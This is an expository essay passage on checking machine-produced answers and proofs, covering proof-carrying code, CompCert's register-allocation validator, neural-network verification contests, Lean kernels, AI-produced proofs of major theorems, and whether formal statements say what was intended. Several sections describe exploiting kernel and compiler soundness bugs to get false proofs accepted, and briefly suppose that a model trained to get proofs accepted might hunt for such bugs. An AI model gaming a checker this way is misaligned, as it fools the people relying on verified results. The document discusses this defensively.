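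4. It checks that the supplied proof proves exactly this formula. If so, it runs the filter without further checks.

The third step stops a supplier from passing off a proof about some other program. In one of the paper's examples, a program may change a data word only if a neighbouring word, the tag, is not zero. The formula for a program that tests the tag first is roughly "if the tag is not zero, writing the data word is allowed", which follows from the policy. Without the test, the formula would be "writing the data word is allowed", and the old proof would no longer match it.

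Necula and Lee wrote four filters and measured the cost of checking them on a computer with a 175 MHz processor:

| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Checking time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

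The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Producing a proof that needed no human help took 5 to 10 seconds, at least two thousand times as long as checking it. The proof checker was about five pages of C.

The usual alternative was to interpret each filter and check every memory access as it happened, which made filters about ten times slower. After 1,200 packets, or roughly a second of traffic on the recorded network, the TCP filter had saved as much time over interpretation as the initial proof check took. It took 28,000 packets to save that much time over a faster technique that inserts checks into the machine code.

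Generating proofs was the main difficulty. Necula and Lee's theorem prover sometimes got stuck until a programmer supplied another fact about arithmetic, and programs with loops needed extra annotations. The proofs also covered only safety, so a filter that discarded every packet would have passed.

Proof-carrying code combines the two strategies. The operating system checks one answer, the filter, without trusting its author. But the certificate is a proof about every packet the filter could receive, so the system can refuse the filter only at installation, not while it is running.

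### CompCert's two methods

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into machine instructions. An error in the compiler can undo any guarantee proved about the original code, which is a serious concern for software in critical systems such as aircraft. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers set out to prove that the translation preserves the program's behaviour. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) divides the later stages of the translation into about ten passes. For most of CompCert's passes, the developers used the proof assistant Coq to prove once that the pass is correct for every program.

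They treated one part of *register allocation* differently. Registers are the few storage places inside the processor, and a program usually has more variables than registers. Two variables can share a register only if the program never needs both values at once. To assign registers, one can draw a graph with a vertex for each variable and an edge between any two variables that conflict. Each colour stands for a register, and one tries to colour the vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour.

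Finding such a colouring is NP-complete, so compilers use heuristics. CompCert's heuristic was effective but complicated. Checking a colouring only requires looking at each edge. According to a post by an intern at Gallium, the French research group where CompCert was developed, the compiler ran an unproved colouring program and passed every result to a checker that the developers had proved correct. If the checker rejected the colouring, compilation stopped.

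Other researchers later proved the colouring heuristic itself correct, in a proof of 4,800 lines. *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling* (Rideau and Leroy, 2010) instead leaves even more of the work unproved. Variables that don't fit into registers must "spill" into memory, and CompCert's proved method was naive, storing each spilled variable after every change and loading it again before every use. This was good enough for the PowerPC, which has many registers, but not for x86 processors, which have few. Rideau and Leroy called proving a better method "a daunting task" and proved a validator instead. It compares the code before and after allocation, so it can work with any allocator that makes the usual kinds of change.

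For example, suppose a function takes x and y, computes z = x + y and then w = z × x, and returns w. A faulty allocator keeps x in register A and y in register B, but also puts z and w in A. The compiled code computes A = A + B and then A = A × A. With x = 3 and y = 4, it returns 49 instead of 21.

The validator works backwards from the end and keeps a list of which variable must equal which register:

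1. At the return, w must equal A.
2. Before the multiplication, z must equal A and x must equal A.
3. The addition overwrites A with the new value of z but leaves x unchanged, so the validator can no longer guarantee that x equals A. It rejects the code.

Rideau and Leroy needed 900 lines of Coq to prove this validator correct. The proofs for CompCert's existing register allocation and spilling took 4,300 lines and left the colouring heuristic unproved. Including the heuristic brought the total to more than 10,000 lines. Running the validator added 6% to compilation time. On CompCert's test programs, it raised no false alarms and found several mistakes in Rideau and Leroy's spilling code.

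The Gallium intern replaced the allocator with one that used integer programming and reused the validator, after updating it for changes elsewhere in CompCert. Because the validator checked its output, the new allocator needed no correctness proof. With it, however, CompCert took about five minutes to compile a set of benchmarks that it normally compiled in two seconds, and the compiled programs were not consistently faster. *Optimizations and security in the CompCert verified compiler* (Monniaux, 2023) describes an extension that reorders instructions with an unproved program, then uses a checker that has been proved correct to confirm that the new order is equivalent to the original.

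Proving a pass outright still has the advantage that it can guarantee the pass always succeeds. A validator may reject correct code, and no validator can recognise every correct translation, because no procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave the same. Rideau and Leroy's validator recognises changes such as renaming variables and inserting moves between registers and memory. Validation suits an algorithm that is complicated and likely to change, while a direct proof is more attractive for a simple pass that will not change.

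### Proving properties of neural networks

Checking a neural network's answers seems better than proving the network correct, because networks are complicated and change with every round of training. Researchers have nevertheless made progress on proving properties of trained networks. Much of this work concerns networks with *ReLU* units, which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

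Suppose a network with two such units computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and we want to prove that y is at most 1 whenever x lies between −1 and 1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the bounds shows only that y is at most 2. We can prove the tighter bound by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second unit returns 0 and y = x. If x is at most 0, the first unit returns 0 and y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1.

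Current tools combine these two techniques by computing bounds and splitting into cases where the bounds are too loose. The number of cases can double with each unit, so a network with 300 units, which is tiny by current standards, could need 2³⁰⁰ cases. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a given property is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no method avoids this kind of growth on every network.

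The yearly VNN-COMP competition shows what sizes of neural network researchers try to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists networks with about 100 to 138 million parameters, or learned numbers. The largest, an image classifier called VGGNet16, was also in the previous year's contest, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

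A tool that attempts one of the contest's large networks may not prove much about it. The tasks are also narrow. The 18 tasks for VGGNet16 concern small changes to particular images, some to a single pixel. A well-known benchmark for aircraft collision avoidance has 13,000 parameters and five inputs. Vision transformers share their basic architecture with language models, but full-sized ones are so hard to verify that the benchmark uses versions with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, while many language models have billions.

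The competition awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the one that reports that a property fails must produce a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. A tool that reports that the property holds doesn't have to supply a certificate. If it is wrong and no other tool finds a counterexample, the error can go unnoticed.

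This matters for the second-place tool, vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anyone can confirm its counterexamples without trusting AI-written code, but anyone who relies on its claim that a property holds has to trust that code.

Checking a network's answers avoids the problem of size. Checking the factors of RSA-896 would have taken the same number of steps whether Claude had a thousand parameters or a trillion.

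### When the checker refuses

Someone using a checker may end up with no answer even if the generator was right, for instance because the certificate was wrong. This happened to Agate, an early version of a verification tool, at VNN-COMP 2026. A late bug in the code that prepared its counterexamples made them invalid, which its developer gives as one cause of its poor result.

The generator and checker must also agree on a certificate format, and the generator has to do extra work to produce each certificate. Rideau and Leroy's allocator had to supply a map linking each instruction in the new code to the one it came from. In proof-carrying code, both sides must use the same logic and proof encoding. An existing program that returns only an answer may need substantial changes to produce a certificate as well.

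How much a refusal matters depends on when it happens. If CompCert stops because its checker has rejected a colouring, a programmer loses some time, but no faulty code reaches an aircraft. Control software can't wait for another attempt during a flight, so it needs an immediate fallback. One solution is to keep a simple, proven method and use it whenever the checker rejects an answer from the better but untrusted method. A compiler could fall back on naive spilling and produce slower code. The untrusted method then affects only the quality of the result, but somebody still has to build a trusted reasoner for the fallback.

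## The cost and reliability of checking machine-written proofs

CompCert's validator checked only register allocations. A proof assistant has to check proofs of any theorem its users can state, and it comes with much other software, including *tactics*, programs that search for the steps of a proof. A bug in any of this software might make the assistant accept a false theorem. Designers of proof assistants have found two ways to build them so that users need to trust only a small part of the program.

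### Milner's theorems and de Bruijn's proof objects

Robin Milner's first proof assistant, Stanford LCF, stored every proof in full. In 1972 it ran on a computer that could address little more than a megabyte of memory, and the proofs soon filled that memory. For the next version, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep only the theorems. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) quotes a comparison of this approach to a lecturer erasing the early parts of a proof from a small blackboard to make room for the later ones.

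A system that discards the proof needs another way to guarantee that there was one. Milner made "theorem" a protected type of data. Other parts of the program can store theorems and pass them around, but they can create a new one only by calling an inference rule from a fixed list. One rule takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". A faulty tactic may call the rules in a useless order or prove something the user didn't want, but it can't create a theorem that doesn't follow from the rules, because the programming language rejects code that tries to build one without calling them. HOL, the proof assistant that Harrison and Théry connected to Maple, uses this design.

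The LCF design leaves no certificate, so someone who doubts a theorem has to either repeat the run that produced it or trust that run and the protected code.

A proof assistant meets the *de Bruijn criterion*, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, by storing the complete low-level proof as a certificate that a small independent program can check. This stored proof is called a *proof object* or *proof term*. It may take up megabytes, but the checker only has to check that each step follows one of a few rules. Paulson points out that people who distrust the proof completely can write the checker themselves, so that they need to trust only their own program and the logic.

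### What Lean's kernel does with a proof term

Lean meets the de Bruijn criterion. Its tactics turn what the user writes into a proof term, which the kernel checks. Lean's logic is a *type theory*, in which every statement is a type and a proof of it is an expression of that type. Checking a proof is therefore much like checking that a program doesn't add a number to a piece of text.

Take the statement "if A and B, then B and A". One proof term for it is a function that receives h, a proof of "A and B", and returns the two parts of h in the opposite order. The kernel works out the type of this function from the inside:

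1. h has type "A and B".
2. The second part of h has type B, and the first part has type A.
3. The pair made of the second part and then the first has type "B and A".
4. The whole function has type "if A and B, then B and A".

This is the statement to be proved, so the kernel accepts the term. If the generator had not swapped the parts, step 3 would have given "A and B", and the kernel would have rejected the proof.

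Sometimes the kernel must evaluate expressions before it can compare them. For example, it can check a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 by evaluating both sides and finding the same number. Even a short proof term can require a very long computation, so a proof's length is only a rough guide to how much computation it takes to check.

All this assumes that the logic is consistent. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, refers doubtful mathematicians to a 1997 paper by B. Werner. Werner showed how to translate ordinary set theory into the kind of type theory that Lean uses, and how to translate one version of that type theory back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A mathematician who accepts those axioms has little reason to worry about type theory itself.

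### The Riemann hypothesis, checked in a day

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, states that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. He released it as Lean code and called the argument "incredibly long at the moment". The code has 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Reading it at one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months.

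The people who maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day, in Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They applied four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before Alpöge's announcement:

1. The formal statement matches the informal one.
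2. The code compiles.
3. The compiled code proves that formal statement and not a different one.
4. The proof is valid.

The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. It dates from the work described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025). Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same proof.

The third criterion guards against a theorem that appears to state one thing but actually states another. Lean lets users change how it translates source code into proof terms, and *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* notes that the code for doing this can also run arbitrary commands. A large library could therefore show the words "Riemann hypothesis" above a theorem about something else. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two programs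 then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the one in the file.

For the fourth criterion, the checkers read an *export*, a file that lists every definition and proof term and contains no executable code. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives its size as 61.6 GB. The checker con-leche accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads (parallel streams of computation). An older checker, nanoda, took 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 threads. That comes to about 3.5 thread-hours for con-leche and 36.9 for nanoda. Con-leche needed about 50 GB of memory, and Sutherland advises having about 100 GB for the full procedure, which compares the statements and runs several checkers. A computer with eight threads of the same speed and enough memory could run con-leche on the proof in about half an hour.

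The checks also listed the three axioms the theorem depends on, all of which are standard in Lean. If Claude had left a gap in the argument or assumed something without proof, the list would have included an extra axiom.

Anyone can repeat Sutherland's checks without Claude, because he published the export, its digital fingerprints and the commands. This matters because he ran the checks with Claude Code, and Claude had helped produce the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo. He recompiled all the modules, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the result.

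Some checkers initially failed to verify the proof because of their own limitations, not because of errors in it. The versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, that came with Lean at the time didn't support one of the types in the proof, so Sutherland used a newer version of con-leche. Another checker, lean4lean, stopped before finishing five modules that required long computations, but accepted them once Sutherland raised its step limit.

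### A 76,000-line version

In his announcement, Alpöge predicted that the argument would shrink a great deal, "likely immediately". Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length.

Rubinstein checked this version too. Its 794 modules compiled, and six kernels accepted the proof after five hours. Con-leche had checked the long version by itself in minutes, but this run included Lean's own kernels, which use a single thread. Both versions proved the same theorems, so nobody had to work out how the two proofs were related.

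Mathematicians knew within a day that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but a readable explanation of why is taking longer. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the argument with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The draft of 22 November has 265 pages and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not fully prove.

### Thirteen million lines for Fermat

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took experts months to verify. In August 2026, Claude translated a simplified version of the argument into Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the work took 11 days and about six billion output tokens and produced 13 million lines of code, or roughly 460 tokens per line. By comparison, people wrote the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture,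 on the densest packing of spheres, by hand. It has about 500,000 lines and, according to Hales, took about 20 work-years.

According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof consists of 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The Claude agents usually reviewed a statement before trying to prove it, which saved effort by catching several false ones early. The result doesn't depend on this review, because Lean's kernel would have rejected any proof of a false lemma.

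Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code. He put it in a sandbox, since AI-written code could in theory delete his files, and tried to compile it. His machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

Compiling takes a lot of computation, partly because Lean has to rerun the tactics to produce the proof terms. Compiling is part of producing the certificate. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem holds can skip it and check someone else's export, as Sutherland's instructions for the Riemann proof allow. A sound checker would reject the export if its maker had changed a step so that it no longer followed from the rules.

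### Bugs in the kernels

A kernel is a program, and AI models have become good at finding bugs in programs. In early 2026, people working with Claude found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq (formerly Coq), the proof assistant that CompCert's developers had used. Rocq's developers already kept a public list of critical bugs going back to version 8.0.

A single bug of this kind can be serious, because once a kernel accepts a contradiction, a generator can use it to "prove" any theorem in a few more valid steps.

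The clearest case is a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Ramana Kumar produced with AI assistance and published on 25 July. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the "disproof".

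The proof was wrong, and in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda checked that part, but Kumar was using a version about a week old, which had an unrelated bug. The proof's error was where neither program would detect it. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July, and Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour.

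The bug did not affect ordinary use, because Lean's normal front end would have caught the bad definition. An attacker had to bypass the front end and send the definition straight to the kernel. But the recommended procedure for suspicious proofs could not stop this attack, according to the Lean release notes of 28 July. An earlier kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, was less serious. Exploiting it required a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel, according to the Lean notes of 22 July, and the recommended procedure keeps the two in separate processes.

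It is uncertain whether an AI system would look for such a bug when asked for a proof. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an agent try this without being told to. The Lean reference manual nevertheless treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious, which seems the right policy for models whose training rewards accepted proofs.

False proofs can also exploit code outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, presents one only a few lines long. Lean can save time by running compiled code and accepting the result, and the company found an operation for which the compiled code and the logical definition disagreed. Lean's editor displayed its usual marks for a checked proof, but the list of axioms contained an extra entry showing that the proof relied on the compiler.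 A reader who accepted only the three standard axioms, as the checkers of the Riemann proof did, would have rejected it.

### More kernels, and kernels with proofs

One remedy is to check each proof with several kernels written by different people. If one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, at least one of them has a bug or lacks a feature. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection. The Lean developers who run it also maintain a set of test cases and have asked for more proofs that a kernel should reject.

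Checking a proof with several kernels protects well against accidental errors, since two programs seldom make the same mistake in the same place. It protects less well against an attacker, who can look for one bug in each kernel and build a proof that uses them all. The kernels may also share more than they appear to. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because it reused that part of the official kernel's code.

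Breitner, of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, wanted a checker that could not accept a false proof. On 30 July he began work on a version of nanoda that justified each of its steps in set theory, so that a mistake in its code would make a justification fail rather than let a false theorem through. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but justifying every step made it too slow.

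CompCert's developers had faced the same choice between checking each result and proving the program correct once. Breitner turned to proving the program correct with con-leche. Claude wrote the kernel and its correctness proof under his close supervision. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, one can interpret every type in it as a set and every expression as a member of the corresponding set. A contradiction corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can never accept a proof of a contradiction.

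The guarantee does not slow checking. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking Mathlib, and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

The proof about con-leche makes assumptions of its own:

- The set theory that it uses is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, since Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.
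- The official Lean kernel was right to accept the proof. A bug there would matter only if Claude's proof happened to depend on it, or exploited it.
- Lean's compiler translated con-leche correctly, and the *runtime*, the supporting code that manages memory and handles large numbers, works as it should.

The last assumption can fail in practice. In kirancodes.me's *Who watches the watchers*, a Claude agent ran a Lean compression program more than 105 million times on automatically generated inputs. The agent found no memory faults in the program, which came with a proof of correctness, but it did find a bug in the Lean runtime that the program runs on.

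To address this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Con-ron uses a different compiler and runtime, so a false proof would have to exploit a fault in each to pass both checkers. The Collatz "disproof" did get past two programs by exploiting a fault in each, but those faults were mistakes in how the programs checked proofs, which the new proofs rule out.

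### Paulson's case against proof objects

Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a different lesson from the Collatz episode. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he compares storing proof objects to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown. In his analogy, towing the spare causes the breakdown, and the spare doesn't work either.

Paulson's complaint is partly about memory, but the more serious part is that systems with proof objects tend to put too much into their kernels. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for *inductive types*, which users define by listing the ways to construct their members. For example, each whole number can be constructed from 0 by repeatedly adding 1. The July bug was in the code for a complicated form of these types. Isabelle and the HOL family start from a few axioms and derive such types outside the kernel. A mistake in the derivation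 can make a proof fail, but it can't produce a contradiction. Paulson admits that the derivations are like "breaking rocks", and that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. For someone who cares most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light, HOL4, or Candle, a version of HOL Light with its own proof of correctness.

Paulson also wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got through a kernel. Two days later, de Moura's postmortem gave some contrary evidence. After the Collatz report, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had searched Lean's kernel with an AI system specialised in security and found more mistakes, all of which the independent checker nanoda caught. This only partly answers Paulson, because the errors came from a deliberate search and not from a proof that someone had put forward as genuine, but it suggests that a second kernel would have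 stopped most attacks of this kind.

De Moura's main defence is that proof terms let the kernel check proofs in isolation. Some people had proposed restricting what Lean code can do, to stop anyone sending a bad definition to the kernel. He replied that an attacker could also write the compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad proofs by itself, in a separate process.

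The Riemann proof supports de Moura on this point. Once someone had made the export, others could check it without running any of the 17 million lines. In a pure LCF system, a theorem exists only inside the program that produced it, so anyone who doubted the proof would have had to run Alpöge's code. Con-leche needed 50 GB of memory, which is a lot, but many servers have that much. Paulson has a stronger case on the size of the kernel. While working on his first checker, Breitner wrote a tool that constructs all of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones, which is much the kind of work Paulson recommends.

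Neither proposes removing the trusted kernel. The kernel must never accept a false proof, whatever input it receives, so the checking strategy still needs one trusted reasoner, but that reasoner can be small enough for people to reimplement independently, try to break and prove correct.

### Libraries of a billion lines

Formal libraries are growing faster than the tools for checking them. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines and more than 700 contributors. In October 2026, de Moura mentioned a development of more than 50 million lines for a single theorem, and proposals for libraries of more than a billion lines. He wrote that the current way of using external kernels does not scale to this size.

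The figures for the Riemann proof give a rough idea of how hard it would be to check a billion-line library. If the export size and the time and memory needed for checking grew in proportion to the number of lines, the export would be about 3.6 terabytes. Con-leche would take a little over three hours to check it on the same 64 threads, which is manageable, but it would need nearly 3 terabytes of memory.

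The larger problem is that a library changes all the time. An external kernel currently starts again from a fresh export after each change, even a change to a single lemma. De Moura wants a more compact binary export format and incremental external checkers, which would only need to examine new or altered definitions and proofs and whatever depends on them.

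## Whether the checked statement is the intended one

A sound kernel certifies the formal statement that it receives and nothing else. Whether that statement says what its author meant is a separate question, and Buzzard put it first among his four criteria for trusting a Lean proof. His Xena post gives a definition that compiles and looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

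In Lean, 0 is a natural number. Setting a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement is false. Fermat's theorem is about positive numbers, and the definition leaves out that condition.

People would notice this mistake fairly soon, because a sound checker rejects every attempted proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is worse. Suppose someone tries to repair the definition by adding the condition 0 < a, but types c < a instead. Then aⁿ alone is larger than cⁿ, so aⁿ + bⁿ can't equal cⁿ, and the proof takes a line or two. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, and a file called "Fermat's Last Theorem" would contain a valid proof of a trivial statement.

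Mistakes in real projects are subtler. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes one that Scharf pointed out in 2017 in Hales's work on the Kepler conjecture. Hales stated that a packing of equal spheres fills at most a share π/√18 + c/r of a ball of radius r, where the constant c could depend on the packing. The intended statement has a single c for all packings. The two differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a c". Both imply that no packing exceeds π/√18, or about 74.05%, as r grows. With a single c, every packing fills less than 75% of a ball whose radius is above about 105c. In the weaker version, some packings might need a far larger ball than others to get below 75%.

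Such an error can also lie in a definition, or in a definition that another definition uses. Adams pointed this out in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, after the first three formal proofs of major theorems. Hardly anyone outside those projects had examined the proofs, and he proposed that independent experts audit such work.

### Short statements with many definitions

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a Lean proof. Kallel and El Louadi found that the proofs take up 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes. OpenAI had put the statements in separate files, so a reader who trusts Lean's kernel can skip the proofs, which make up more than 99.7% of the code.

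The statements are harder to read than their size suggests, because they introduce 218 definitions to state 38 theorems and don't use Mathlib's definitions of the main notions. The file on the closest vector problem, on which some encryption schemes rely, defines its own Turing machines, verifiers and version of NP. If any of those definitions is wrong, a theorem that the problem is hard may not mean what it appears to. OpenAI describes the whole release in its records as "agent-reviewed", which suggests, but doesn't prove, that no human expert had checked the definitions.

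One of the ten results led to a dispute. Connes's rigidity conjecture is roughly that one can recover certain infinite groups from an algebra built out of them. OpenAI's model produced a counterexample. Within a day, a critic claimed that the groups in the counterexample violate one of the conjecture's conditions. Others found an apparent error in the critique and questioned whether the critic's institution existed. After four weeks the dispute was still open, and some participants had resorted to asking language models which side was right.

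It seems that reading the formal statement could settle this case, though Kallel and El Louadi think it can't, because the doubt concerns lemmas inside the proof. By their own account, the statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way, so a sound kernel has already checked that the groups satisfy it and that every lemma applies where the proof uses it. The other definitions still had to be compared with their usual meanings. For example, the file defines a condition called property (T) by considering only objects in the same "universe" as the group (a size level in Lean's type theory), and an expert has to judge whether this restriction is harmless. Someone who knows both this field and Lean could read the whole 223-line statement in an afternoon, but very few people know both.

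OpenAI's October release was larger and less uniform, with 722 papers, about 45% of which had some Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 results with code, and for around 38 of those, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. An attached Lean file is therefore weak evidence for a paper's main claim until someone has read the statement in it.

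Some theorems need long statements. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic groups from which mathematicians can build every other finite group: several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. Axiom, an AI company, has announced a formal proof of the classification. The statement it proves relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked its definitions of the sporadic groups.

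He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of one sporadic group described a different group by mistake, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist. But the proof would not reveal a definition that covers too much. If "sporadic" accidentally applied to every finite group, the theorem would be trivially true.

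### A regress that ends with a reader

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can, even in principle, check whether a formal statement matches the question its author had in mind. They extend an argument that the philosopher James Fetzer made in 1988 about programs and physical computers. A mechanical check can compare only formal objects, so to check a formal statement S against an informal question Q, a program must have a formal version of Q, S′. Someone must then ask whether S′ is faithful to Q, which is the original problem again. The regress stops only when a person judges that some formal statement means what they intended. A language model can read both texts and assess whether they match, but then people have to trust that assessment.

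The argument shows that human judgement is necessary, but not that it has to be difficult. It is easier when the statement uses definitions from a shared library. Experts reviewed Mathlib's definitions, and many later theorems depend on them, so a wrong definition would probably have caused trouble somewhere. Mathlib already contained the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, for example. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist, even if the files get longer. *EconCSLib* (2026) presents an AI-generated Lean library for research on economics and computation, with an interface that helps people validate statements, and claims that someone who reads Lean can do this reasonably quickly.

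Putting the statement and the proof in separate files also helps. Axiom's prover does this, according to *Record compositions of alternating permutations and noncommutative symmetric functions* (2026). In that project the prover wrote both files, so somebody still had to read the statement. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP∗ = RE* (2026) describes a more thorough procedure for a theorem in quantum complexity theory. A program confirmed that the proved statement matched one in a separate repository. The team and an author of the original mathematical paper then audited the statement and every definition it depends on, down to Lean's primitives, looking for weakened conclusions and unintended hypotheses.

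Researchers are also building tools to compare statements, and *ProofVMM* (2026), a scheme for auditing Lean proofs, cites several. The regress limits what these tools can guarantee about informal text, but comparing two formal statements is an ordinary mathematical problem. Suppose two people formalise Fermat's Last Theorem separately and one of them forgets to exclude zero. That person's statement is false and the other is true, so nobody can prove them equivalent, and the failed attempt is a sign that something is wrong. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, also thought that redundant specifications help. They help less if both writers make the same mistake, which is more likely if both are copies of one language model.

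Kallel and El Louadi conclude that making proofs easy to check doesn't reduce the total work of verifying a result and only moves it to the people who read statements. Their own figures make this hard to believe, because even several days spent on 223 lines is far less than the months experts spent checking Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Their argument about how fast results arrive is stronger. OpenAI reported spending less than $2,000 on computation for each problem, so companies can produce checked theorems much faster than the few specialists in a field can read the statements. Reading a statement is also less rewarding than reading a proof, because the reader doesn't learn a new technique. Kallel and El Louadi propose that journals name, credit and if possible pay whoever certifies the statement.

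### What the Navier–Stokes critique shows

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop a singularity in finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem on these equations has four versions, and *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) explains that the result settles the two in which an external force may act on the fluid. The unforced versions remain open, and a casual reader could easily miss the difference. That paper also has its own Lean library, whose theorems are about sequences and functions of real numbers. The fluid equations enter only through hypotheses. The paper discloses this, but someone who saw only the words "verified in Lean" would not know it.

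Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's written proof with its Lean proof and found that the two differ. They first illustrate the problem with a small example. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is nonnegative whenever x ≥ −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The wrong proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) = 1. ChatGPT instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof, which compiled even though the original argument is wrong.

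Lemma 8.6 in OpenAI's paper concerns an equation whose solution depends on a given function F. It bounds the first m derivatives of the solution using m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest theorem in the Lean code uses m + 5. The paper's argument leads to a sum of (1 + |k|)⁻³ over pairs of whole numbers k. The number of pairs at a distance of about n from the origin is roughly proportional to n, so their combined contribution is roughly proportional to 1/n², and the sum is finite. The Lean proof uses the fourth power instead, which requires one more derivative. Elsewhere, the paper and the code use different methods to bound the effect of pressure, and they get different bounds.

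Neither difference casts doubt on the theorem. F is smooth, meaning it has derivatives of every order, so the extra one is always available, and the kernel has checked the whole Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues concede this, writing that the code "merely tells us that the theorem is correct". They object to using the Lean proof as evidence for the written one. Their objection matters to a mathematician who wants to cite Lemma 8.6 in other work, because the kernel has checked only the version with the extra derivative. Someone who only wants to know whether blow-up can occur can rely on the Lean proof, provided that the final statement is right.

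They also argue that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program ever stops. This result concerns a method that would have to work on every possible text, so it doesn't establish how hard it is to read one particular theorem about fluids.

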